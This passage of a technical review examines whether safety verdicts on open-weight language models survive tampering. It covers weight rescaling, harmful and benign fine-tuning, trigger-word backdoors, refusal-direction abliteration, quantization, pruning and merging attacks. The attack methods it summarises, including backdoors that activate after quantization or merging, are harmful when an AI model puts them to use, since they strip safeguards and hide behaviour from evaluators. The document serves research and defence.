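Nearly all experiments support a verdict only for the attacks tried. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 models, searching over configurations for each pair, and the worst attack on every model reached a harmfulness score above 0.74. This is conclusive evidence that the models are vulnerable, but if one had resisted all nine attacks, the result would have shown only that those attacks failed. The quickest attack that testers find gives an upper limit on the hitting time over the whole family of attacks, and a certificate gives a lower limit.

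The upper limit on the number of updates can be high. As Hossain and colleagues note, papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of updates. Outside testers have confirmed resistance to only several hundred. The *Immunization* paper advises defenders to attack their own model as someone who knows the defence would, for example by trying a different kind of optimiser if the defence works by obstructing ordinary gradient descent.

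### Why weight distance misleads

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and computes f(x) = a·b·x. It becomes harmful once a·b reaches 1. Its developer releases it with b = 0, so it always outputs 0. The checkpoints (a, b) = (10, 0) and (0.1, 0) compute the same function, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart.

From (10, 0), an attacker only has to raise b to 0.1, so the nearest harmful weights are about 0.1 away. From (0.1, 0), both weights have to grow, and the nearest harmful point is about (1.03, 0.97), a distance of about 1.34. A developer could correctly certify that no harmful model lies within 1 of the second checkpoint. But an attacker can multiply a by 100 without changing any output, and then raise b by 0.1. The certificate is still correct, but it doesn't protect against this attack, because the route goes far beyond the certified distance.

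The trick works because multiplying a by any positive number c and dividing b by c leaves the product a·b unchanged. This kind of function-preserving rescaling is also possible in real networks. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) describes it for networks built from rectifiers, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying the weights into a layer of rectifiers by c and dividing the weights out of it by c doesn't change the network's output, so every such network has infinitely many equivalent versions. Language models can be rescaled similarly in attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words matter, because attention multiplies "query" weights by "key" weights. An attacker can rescale these weights in one pass over the model file, without data or training.

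Distance is also a poor predictor in practice. Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge, and some researchers had hoped that moving a model's weights further would make the knowledge harder to bring back. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 30 unlearned models in *Distance Is Not Enough*. The rank correlation between distance and how much knowledge returned under attack was −0.36, where −1 would mean that distance ranked the models perfectly. A score based on which weights had moved reached −0.78. Without the models made by their own method, the figures were −0.10 and −0.74. Random noise that ruined a model also moved its weights a long way, so distance alone made ruined models look the most robust.

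### Rescaling and the certificate ceiling

Rescaling changes how fast a model learns because gradient descent depends on which weights are used to express the model. In the two-weight model, the rescaled weight is b′ = b/c. A small change in b′ changes b by c times as much, so the loss is c times as steep in b′, and an update changes b′ by c times as much as it would have changed b. Converting back to b multiplies the change by c again. Training the rescaled model at learning rate η is therefore the same as training the original with a learning rate of c²η for b and η/c² for a.

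With c = 100, the rate for b goes up 10,000 times. At η = 0.01 and a target of a·b = 1, the checkpoint (10, 0) gets there in a single update, while (0.1, 0) needs more than 500 to come within 1%. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues prove the general version. If the rescaling multiplies the list of weights by a matrix M, then ordinary gradient descent on the rescaled model matches this update on the original:

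θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η P ∇L(θₜ), with P = M⁻¹M⁻ᵀ

Here M⁻ᵀ is the inverse of M with its rows and columns swapped. The matrix P stretches the step in some directions and shrinks it in others.

Sometimes an attacker can get the same effect as rescaling by choosing a better learning rate. In an experiment with Pythia-160M, a small open language model, the researchers shrank one frozen matrix to 2% of its size, and the median time to learn a task rose from 1 update to 306. Raising the learning rate would have cancelled this delay exactly. In a full network, rescaling speeds up some weights relative to others, which no single learning rate can copy. The researchers rescaled one of their scrubbed BERT-Tiny models and used the best of three learning rates for each version. In a single run, recovery fell from 280 updates to 25. The ordinary model needed 75, so the scrubbed model went from a worse starting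 point to a better one, unless the ordinary model speeds up as much when rescaled. Rescaling also changed which of two much larger models relearned faster, one of them trained on filtered data.

A general limit follows. Suppose that someone calculates a certificate from a property that rescaling does not affect, such as anything measured from the model's answers. The certificate then gives the same number for every equivalent version of the model. To be correct for all of them, the number can be no larger than the hitting time of the fastest version:

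B(γ(θ)) ≤ the smallest τ(θ′; A) among all rescaled versions θ′ of θ

For the two-weight model at η = 0.01, that ceiling is one update. A property that changes under rescaling, such as weight distance, can have a larger value for the slower version. That value may be right for an attacker who trains the weights as given, but it isn't robust if the family includes attackers who rescale them first.

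The ceiling doesn't rule out useful certificates, because even the fastest version of some models might be slow. The equivalence is exact only for plain gradient descent, so other optimisers need their own analysis. Rescaling weights that the attacker then keeps frozen may make no difference.

When a measure differs between versions of a network that make the same predictions, one repair is to take its smallest value over all those versions. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) does this for curvature, defining a network's sharpness as the smallest value among its rescaled versions. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, found a similar fault in a robustness certificate built on a network's last layer. Adding the same numbers to the weights of every output class leaves all predictions unchanged but can make the quantity behind the certificate arbitrarily large. Opazo's repair also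 uses the smallest value among the equivalent versions.

For weight distance, the repair can reduce the smallest distance to zero, because the harmful weights get closer to the rescaled checkpoint as the attacker multiplies a by a larger c. In a real model, the limited precision of stored numbers would stop this at some point.

### Choosing a definition

| Set of models | Can anyone compute it? | Does it match what real actors do? | Does it survive rescaling? |
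|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of weight distance | Yes, and proofs can cover all of it | Poorly, since attackers can leave the ball | No |
| Altered training examples | Only for a fixed recipe, and not by testing | Well for fine-tuning services, badly for open weights | Only while the company holds the weights |
| Number of updates | Easily for one attack, with great difficulty for a family | Partly, since updates are cheap | Only if the family of attacks includes rescaling |
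| Compute or money | As an estimate, without proof | Best of the five | Yes, since rescaling costs almost nothing |
| List of operations | Yes, if the list is short and each item has a limit | Well for honest users | Only if rescaling is on the list |

Defining the reachable set by the attacker's budget does best on both realism and rescaling. An attacker can turn one equivalent version of a model into another almost for free, so both cost nearly the same to corrupt. However, nobody knows how to prove a bound in dollars, so a developer who uses this definition has to rely on attacks that testers have tried. Those tests should include rescaling before training and report the cost of the whole search as well as the length of the successful run.

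A ball, meaning every model within a fixed distance of the original, has the opposite problem. It allows proofs about the whole set, but attackers can produce models outside it, so it mainly suits cases where people fine-tune the model in good faith.

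## Ten harmful examples and edits without training

We can set a budget for how far someone may move from a checkpoint without knowing whether any model within that range is dangerous. For models with no special protection against modification, researchers have answered that question by making a dangerous version themselves and recording how much effort it took.

### The 2023 experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service. They trained each model on 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, for five epochs, or full passes through the examples. They then gave each model 330 different harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that the two companies prohibit. GPT-4 graded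 every answer from 1 to 5, and the percentages below are the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful.

Ten examples raised that share from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5, at a cost of less than 20 cents. For Llama-2, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example Llama-2 run used all ten examples in every update, so its five epochs were five updates. At most five updates therefore turned a model that almost never gave the worst grade of answer to harmful requests into one that gave it half the time.

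OpenAI controlled the training and could screen the data, but its screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples. A stricter screen could have caught them, since GPT-4 gave all 100 the worst grade. So the researchers also wrote ten examples with no harmful content, which taught the model to see itself as an obedient assistant. None of the screening tools they tried, including GPT-4, flagged these. After ten epochs of training on them, GPT-3.5 went from 0% to 87.3%. The researchers told OpenAI before they published, so the service may have changed since.

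They also trained GPT-3.5 on 100 harmful examples that each contained three extra "magic words", together with 100 examples of refusal. On the ordinary test the new model scored 4.2%, not far above the original's 1.8%. With the three words added to each request, it scored 63.3%. An evaluator who re-tested the model without knowing about the words would probably have passed it.

### Newer models and a single prompt

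Newer and larger models are no harder to change in this way. In Hossain and colleagues' main experiment, fine-tuning on harmful data brought the average StrongREJECT score across 21 models to 0.82 when it updated all the weights and 0.81 with LoRA. They also tested two larger models, using LoRA and 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, against 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for its smaller relative.

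Russinovich, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GRP-Obliteration*, cut the training data to one prompt with no answer attached. Their method is reinforcement learning with the usual reward reversed. The model writes several answers, a second model scores them by how directly and specifically they carry out the request, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. A penalty for drifting from the original model protects its general ability.

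The prompt asked for a fake news article that could cause panic, which is mild by the standards of these tests. The researchers tried it on 15 models with 7 to 20 billion weights, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models. On Sorry-Bench, a test with 44 categories of harmful request, gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful compliance rose from 13% to 93%, with increases in categories far removed from fake news. Its scores on five of six ability tests rose or barely changed, but its instruction-following score fell from 0.69 to 0.59.

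The same model reached only 46% on StrongREJECT, which accounts for answer quality. The two tests use different prompts, so the gap is only weak evidence that some of the new answers were poor.

Microsoft (2026), where the researchers work, added that the result does not mean current safety training is ineffective, since this training reduces harmful output in many real deployments. That is a fair point for people who run a model as released. Microsoft also advises teams that adapt a model to run safety tests alongside their usual ability tests.

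### Harmless training data

A user with no bad intentions can also damage a safeguard. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for one epoch on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. GPT-3.5's starting figure is higher than before because this test used different standing instructions. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

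Guo, Chen and colleagues (*When Safety Routing Breaks*, 2026) repeated the exercise on newer models and compared full fine-tuning with LoRA. They used 100 or 5,000 Alpaca examples, then measured how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests and how they scored on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: unsafe | Llama-3.1-8B: MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B: unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B: MMLU |
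|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 68.6 | 7.3 | 74.3 |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4 | 55.0 | 63.6 | 69.7 |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4 | 68.2 | 4.5 | 74.2 |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2 | 28.0 | 57.9 | 50.6 |
| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8 | 65.3 | 9.1 | 71.7 |

The Llama model trained on 100 examples with all weights updated lost a fifth of its MMLU score, which makes its result less alarming. Under TAMPERBENCH's limit of a 10% loss, that model would not count as reachable. The Qwen model trained in the same way lost only about 6% and would still count. So would the Llama model trained with LoRA on 5,000 examples, which gave unsafe answers 44.8% of the time and kept 95% of its score.

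Extra safety training beforehand did little to help. Guo and colleagues trained one version of Llama on about 10,000 more refusal examples, which reduced its rate of unsafe answers to 0%. After full fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, the rate was 59.6%.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found no such damage when they trained Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 100 examples from a cleaned version of the same dataset. The model's average harmfulness grade went from 1.01 to 1.00 on a scale that starts at 1. This is consistent with the results of Guo and colleagues, who also found the model still safe after LoRA training on 100 examples. Ordinary data can be nearly harmless or very damaging, depending on how someone trains and for how long.

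Wang and colleagues did find a kind of harmless data that reliably damages safety, even with LoRA. They rewrote ordinary requests so that the model was inclined to refuse them, and kept the original helpful answers. A content filter flagged none of these examples. After 300 updates on such data, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.82 on one set of harmful requests, compared with 1.13 after ordinary data and 4.64 after openly harmful data.

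Their explanation is that the model learns to stop refusing in general. They tested this by inserting the same four alarming keywords into harmless requests. When the keywords always came at the end, the model learned to ignore them there and then complied with 5% of harmful requests. When the keywords were scattered through the text, it complied with 69%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the difference is too large to be due to chance alone.

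*Safety Offset Learning* covers only text, but the problem also occurs in models that take speech as input. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless audio clips, selected by a similarity filter, raised the attack success rate from single digits to as much as 87%.

Even if a verdict applied only to a specified training method, learning rate and number of examples, a set of innocent-looking examples like these could meet every condition and still break the safeguard.

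### Why refusal is so easy to remove

Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples were enough to bring unsafe answers back to 0% after the 100-example run. Restoring the model's sense of what is harmful ought to take much more training if fine-tuning had erased it. In the version with 10,000 extra refusals, making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. They also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one while it processed a harmful request, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliance words. The damaged model apparently still recognised harmful requests, but that recognition no longer controlled how its answers began.

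Abliteration breaks the same link without any training. We can picture a model's activations at one layer as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reviews work by Arditi and colleagues, who compared the average arrow for harmful requests with the average for harmless ones. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activations made 13 chat models refuse, and removing it suppressed refusal.

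Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with refusal along the first and the topic of the request along the second. Removing the refusal component would change an activation of (3, 4) to (0, 4). The activation would still represent the topic, but nothing would push the model to refuse. Since the weights produce the activations, someone can edit the weights so that they add nothing along the refusal direction. The result is an ordinary checkpoint that anyone can copy.

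A budget counted in training updates doesn't cover this edit, because the edit uses none. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) reports that it takes minutes on consumer hardware, and that abliterated copies of essentially every popular model appear within days of release. Small models have their refusals removed too. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 public derivatives of four small models, and the sample it examined included some with refusal removed and some trained on harmful data.

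### More than one direction

Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradient descent instead of comparing averages. They found cones of directions, in which any positive mixture of several basic directions also controls refusal. They also found directions that work independently, so that removing one leaves another's effect intact. Their method lowered scores less than the older one on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

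An attacker may not need to remove all these directions. In one study Young cites, quite different directions gave almost the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. In another, a single dominant direction governed refusal in Llama-3-8B, while smaller ones adjusted it. In practice, a safety verdict depends on whether the edits still work on current models.

Young tested this on five pairs of older and newer models, mostly from the same families, giving every edit the same search budget and limit on how far it could change the model's output. Young then counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused. After edits that remove directions, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below its predecessor's to 37 points above it. After a more flexible kind of edit, the range was from 26 points below to 34 points above.

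Some newer models resisted better, but only one increase in resistance clearly exceeded the variation between runs. It was in OLMo, a family of open models, under the edits that remove directions. In Google's Gemma family, the apparent improvement came from one collection of requests for malicious code and reversed on the public test sets. Young's results are also for an attacker who stops after 100 attempts, and one who kept searching might do better.

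### Compliance and knowledge

These changes give a model little new knowledge. Removing a direction adds no facts, and ten examples can teach very little chemistry. Young cites an experiment in which removing one direction raised a model's compliance with unsafe requests from 0.10 to 0.47 but barely improved its score on security tasks, which rose from 0.46 to 0.50.

The main limit on how harmful a model's nearby descendants can be is therefore the knowledge already in the original. Removing refusals may matter little if the model has little dangerous knowledge, but it exposes a serious capability if the model could guide a competent person through making a pathogen. Neither Qi and colleagues' grades nor a count of refusals distinguishes these cases, because an answer can be fluent, detailed and wrong.

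### Changes in wider conduct

Emergent misalignment, which Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in 2025, is the main evidence that a small amount of training can also change a model's behavior on harmless requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to internal features that represent personas, so a model trained on bad answers in one subject may take on a persona that gives bad answers in others.

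The effect is less dependable than the loss of refusal, since only a minority of the models in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* showed it consistently. For the rest, a misaligned descendant may be further away or need a different kind of training. To challenge a verdict about a model's goals, someone would therefore have to show that that model changes character within the budget, because the refusal results don't establish this.

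### What a verdict can still cover

A claim that every model reachable from Llama-2-7B-Chat in five updates refuses nearly all harmful requests would be false, because Qi and colleagues made one that doesn't. Testing other descendants, however many, could not make the claim true.

The developer could leave such changes out of the covered set, but for open weights that would exclude models that strangers are likely to publish. It could instead drop refusal from the claim and say only that no descendant within the budget gives more dangerous help than tools people already have. The results above neither support nor contradict this narrower claim, because they rarely measure whether the help works.

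The remaining option is to make the model resist such changes. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes one attempt to do this by training models with 7 to 8 billion weights against small detectors of harmfulness in their activations, and updating the detectors as the models changed. The resulting models rarely refuse. When asked how to make a bomb, one gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, interpreting "bomb" as a delicious dish.

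Edits that remove refusal had much less effect on this model, presumably because its safety no longer depended on refusing. But resisting an edit is easier than resisting an attacker who can also train the model. Developers who want to defend against both have had to train their models against simulated attacks.

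## Quantization, pruning and merging

Many people alter a model to make it fit on a laptop, run faster or gain another model's skills, with no interest in its safeguards. Quantization, pruning and merging achieve these goals without any training. Each produces a new checkpoint, so a verdict on the original covers the result only if someone has checked that it does.

### Rounding weights to a grid

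Quantization moves each weight w to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid:

Q(w) = s × round(w / s)

The step s is the gap between grid points. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.0374 becomes 0.04 and a weight of −0.0312 becomes −0.03. Rounding to the nearest grid point moves a weight within the grid's range by at most half a step, which here is 0.005.

The step size depends on the number of bits. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, so quantization tools usually split the weights into small groups, often of 64, and give each group its own grid. If the weights in a group run from −0.07 to 0.08, then 16 points with a step of 0.01 cover the range exactly. Eight bits would allow 256 points over the same range, with a step of about 0.0006, 17 times finer.

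Every possible result of this rounding lies in a box around the original checkpoint, which extends 0.005 on either side of each weight. For a model with 8 billion weights, the box has 8 billion dimensions, so its corners are 0.005 × √8,000,000,000, or about 447, from the centre. Ordinary rounding errors would put the quantized copy about 258 from the centre. Each weight in the copy is therefore close to its original value, but the overall distance between the copy and the original is large.

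People use few quantized copies of a model in practice, because rounding to the nearest point in a fixed format always turns a given checkpoint into the same copy. The popular program llama.cpp runs models from GGUF files, whose standard formats have names such as Q8_0, Q4_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit roughly indicates the bits per weight. Two other common methods, AWQ and GPTQ, use sample text to choose grid values that do little damage, so their results also depend on that text. Even so, a developer can make every standard version of a model in advance and test each one.

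### How refusal changes in quantized copies

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 quantized copies of six small models with the least compressed version available of each model. The table shows the largest change in refusal for each format, up or down, as scored by an AI judge.

| Format | Models tested | Largest change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|
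| Q8_0 | 4 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 51.4 |

AWQ and GPTQ copies use about 4 bits per weight, as Q4_K_M does, so the number of bits cannot explain the difference. Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the problem. In nine copies, seven of them made with AWQ or GPTQ, refusal fell by 12 to 68 points on a second refusal score while the quality of ordinary answers held steady or improved. The largest drop was in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose answers were closer to the reference answers than the original model's were.

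Some of the changes reported in studies like this come from the measuring method. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. According to a detector that searches for refusal phrases, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points at 4 bits. After the researchers calibrated their results against two human annotators' labels, harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. An earlier version of the detector had missed refusals that contained a curly apostrophe or came after a long preamble. The smaller models mostly changed by a few points, but SmolLM2-1.7B refused 18.5 points less often, and 28% of its answers switched between refusing and not refusing.

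The direction of the change isn't consistent. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, each model had to continue from the first eight tokens of a compliant answer to a harmful request. Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 18.0% of the time at full precision and 24.2% at 4 bits. Human labels suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, with wide uncertainty.

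Llama-3.2-3B did not change on that test. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get round refusal, its 4-bit copy complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change on either test.

Kaya and Kadadekar both made GPTQ copies of Llama-3.2-3B. Kaya's copy complied with jailbreak prompts about 5 percentage points less often than the original, while Kadadekar's refused harmful requests about 21 points less often. The studies used different prompts and software, so their results don't contradict each other, but they show that "GPTQ is safe for this model" is too vague to be a verdict.

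Quantization can change behaviours other than refusal. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts that invited it to deceive someone. The original model complied with 42.7% of them and a 4-bit copy with 53.7%. On 300 harmful requests, compliance rose from 14.7% to 19.0%, which is only 13 more answers and could be partly chance.

Quantizing the smaller Qwen3-1.7B to 4 bits seemed to make it much less safe, with harmful compliance rising from 56.7% to 77.6%. But 42% of its answers had become repetitive nonsense, and its score on a coding test fell from 41% to 9%. If the reachable set excluded models that lost too much ability, it would leave out this copy but keep the 4-bit Qwen3-4B, which still followed instructions almost as well as before quantization.

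### Rounding error and random noise

A developer might hope to skip these tests by showing that a model tolerates small random changes to its weights. Kaya's main experiment tested whether rounding error behaves like random noise. Kaya made copies of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B in which the weights moved by the same amount as in quantization but in a different pattern. Some copies had the real rounding errors in shuffled order, and others had random noise.

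These copies changed in both directions, by up to about 7 points, and the average change was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the sign of every real rounding error, the estimated effect on behaviour reversed too, though neither reversed copy on its own differed significantly from the original. Doubling the real errors increased the effect and halving them reduced it.

A rounded copy can therefore differ from the original in a way that random tests would average out. Checks on how well a model predicts ordinary text can also miss the difference. At half the real rounding error, Llama's predictions were almost unchanged, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

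In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that strong enough noise can also weaken safety. They added random numbers to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then measured its harmful answers to a standard set of requests and its perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text badly.

| Version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Perplexity | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
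| Original | 8.3 | 10.7% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 21.0% |
| Weaker noise | 10.4 | 14.7% |
| Stronger noise | 20.8 | 16.7% |

Rounding damaged the model's safety more than the weaker noise did, even though it damaged the model's language less. On two other measures of harmful answers, rounding was again worse than the weaker noise, but the stronger noise was worse than rounding.

Kadadekar offers a possible reason. Units that responded very differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other units. But this was true of both safe and unsafe copies, so it doesn't help predict which copies will be unsafe.

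Liu and colleagues also tried to make the model's safety more robust. After 100 more updates of ordinary safety training, the 4-bit version gave harmful answers 9.0% of the time, down from 21.0%. They then added a refinement that tests the model at randomly shifted weights and moves it towards weights where safety holds up. This lowered the rate on their two other measures but left the 9.0% unchanged, so most of the gain came from ordinary safety training.

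### Pruning

Pruning multiplies every weight by 1 or 0:

W′ = M ⊙ W

Here M is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the weight matrix W, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The simplest rule puts a zero wherever a weight is small. Wanda, a popular refinement, scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its inputs. A weight of 0.02 with inputs of around 50 scores 1.0, and a weight of 0.3 with inputs of around 2 scores 0.6, so Wanda would remove the larger weight first.

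Neither rule accounts for safety. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that this puts refusal at particular risk. Safety training is a tiny part of a model's training, so a rule based on weights' effect on general language can remove those that produce refusals while leaving the model fluent.

The effect of pruning also depends on how many weights are removed. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning with Wanda weakened refusal in vision-language models, with an abrupt change between 30% and 50% of weights removed. At 50% the models gave fewer harmful answers, but mainly because more of their answers were incoherent. Quantizing the same models to 4 bits preserved refusal better.

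Someone can also prune a model on purpose to remove its refusals. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, measured how few weights this takes in two Llama-2 chat models. They identified the weights that mattered for refusing but not for ordinary tasks, and set them to zero. Removing less than 3% of the weights raised the success rate of harmful requests from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. The researchers counted any reply without a typical refusal phrase as a success, so these figures give little indication of whether the answers were useful.

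Later work doesn't support the idea that refusal is stored in a particular 3% of a model. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) disabled refusal in newer models by removing a far smaller set of weights. The 2024 method removes about 2,600 times as many, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two sets had almost no weights in common. Removing any one of several small sets of weights seems to break refusal, so a developer who protects one set has not protected the others. Wei and colleagues had already found that freezing the weights they identified did little to stop fine-tuning attacks. With 50 training examples, the attack still succeeded 91% of the time when almost half of all the weights were frozen.

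Findings agree more on the general region. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong (2026) copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. Weights from the parts of each layer that process each word separately restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights did. In every search, the most useful block was in layers 8 to 11.

Pruning can also work as a defence. Orgad and colleagues removed the weights that most supported harmful answers, between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the total, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Harmful answers fell sharply, even when the researchers disabled refusal or started the answer for the model. But fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers. A verdict on the pruned model could therefore cover attacks through prompts, but not fine-tuned descendants.

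Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tried to make refusal less dependent on a few units. During fine-tuning, they gradually removed the units most important to safety and trained the rest of the model to take over their role. Across four models, this reduced the success of some pruning attacks by up to 90%.

A developer can test a model after standard pruning at, say, 10%, 30% and 50%, but cannot test every possible pruning, since a model with n weights can be pruned in 2ⁿ ways. Targeted pruning, like abliteration, is a deliberate edit that uses no training updates. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have not yet tested tampering defences against hostile pruning, merging or quantization, so a defence that has held up against fine-tuning may still fail against these methods.

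### Merging

The simplest merge is a weighted average of two models with the same design:

θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

If a weight is 0.20 in model A and 0.30 in model B, an equal merge (λ = 0.5) sets it to 0.25. Merging usually works well only when both models are derived from the same original model. Model makers use it to combine skills, for example by merging a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at code.

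The models reachable by merging depend on what other people have published. A hundred compatible models allow 4,950 pairwise merges with equal weights alone, and each new upload adds more. Even if a developer tested every merge possible on release day, others could become possible a day later.

Setting λ to 0 gives model B, so if one compatible model has no safeguards, the set of all merges contains a model with no safeguards, however good A is. This isn't evidence about A, because an attacker could have used B directly. The merges that matter are more dangerous than either of their ingredients, such as one that combines A's expertise with B's lack of safeguards.

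*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) found that common merging methods pass a model's misalignment, along with its skills, to the merged model.

Merges look much better when all the ingredient models are safe. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) describes ten merges, one for each pair from five specialised Llama-2 models. None of the merges answered any of the plain harmful requests in a standard test. However, they inherited weaknesses from their common ancestor, so a single piece of jailbreak text could work across the whole family. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) argues that evaluators should for this reason judge merges using attackers who adapt to the model, rather than simple refusal tests.

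People also merge a chat model with its base model, the version before post-training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tested such merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with the base model's share ranging from 10% to 90%. Scores on a test of toxic language got worse as that share increased, then levelled off at about the base model's score. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed.

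The paper concludes that the base model is a "safety floor", and that merging adds no new risk because anyone can already download the base model. This is reasonable for the two things it measured, but a model with averaged weights will not necessarily behave in a way that falls between the two originals. A base model may have dangerous knowledge but be poor at following instructions. A merge that lost the chat model's refusals but kept its skill at following instructions would be more useful to an attacker than either original.

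Merging can also restore safety that a model lost in fine-tuning. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that do this by combining the fine-tuned weights with safer ones.

### Models that turn harmful after a standard step

In the cases so far, a harmful change was either an accident or the work of the person who changed the model. A model's publisher can also attack the user who changes it. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes models that behave well as released but misbehave, for example by writing insecure code, once a user quantizes them in a standard way.

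Researchers have since built models that do the same after other routine steps. *Mind the Gap* (2025) extends the result to widely used GGUF formats, *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) to pruning, and other work to harmless fine-tuning. In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026), specially made models scored about as well on safety as unmodified ones when tested separately, but after merging, the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.9% to as much as 85.4%.

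Even if an evaluator tested the full-precision model perfectly and correctly judged it safe, the 4-bit copy on a user's laptop could still be harmful. So when the publisher is unknown or untrusted, a safe verdict on the full-precision model is no evidence that its compressed copies are safe. When the publisher is honest, the remaining risk is the kind of accidental change that Kaya and Kadadekar measured, which is usually smaller but which nobody can yet predict without a test.

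### Testing, proving and publishing

The most direct remedy is to test the exact file that people will run. Kaya recommends running each compressed copy and its original on the same prompts, along with an 8-bit copy for comparison. In one test, the judged label differed between the 8-bit copies and their originals on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the overall rate of harmful answers did not change significantly. A few changed labels are therefore not evidence of a problem.

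A test like this needs a lot of prompts. If a share d of the labels changes between two versions, the uncertainty (standard error) in the overall difference is roughly

√(d / n)

where n is the number of prompts. About 17% of labels changed in Kaya's jailbreak test of Llama, so 400 prompts gave an uncertainty of about 2 points. That was enough to detect a drop of 10 points. Detecting a change of 2 points would take about 1,700 prompts.

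Kadadekar proposes a first check that takes less work, based on how much the wording of a model's refusals has changed. It flagged all ten copies with serious or borderline losses of refusal and cleared 23 of the 45 tested. But Kadadekar tuned it on those same copies, so it still needs testing on others.

The software that runs the file can affect the model's answers too. Abbas and colleagues studied LLM.int8(), an 8-bit method that also rounds activations while the model runs. With this method, answers depended on which other prompts were in the same batch. Rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantization did. A thorough test should therefore use the same software and settings users will have.

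Another remedy is to prove that no model in the rounding box exceeds some level of harmfulness. Such a certificate would be especially valuable against dishonest publishers, because it would cover untested copies, including ones built to misbehave after rounding. It would have to allow for some change in behaviour, since Kaya's results show that ordinary rounding can cause it.

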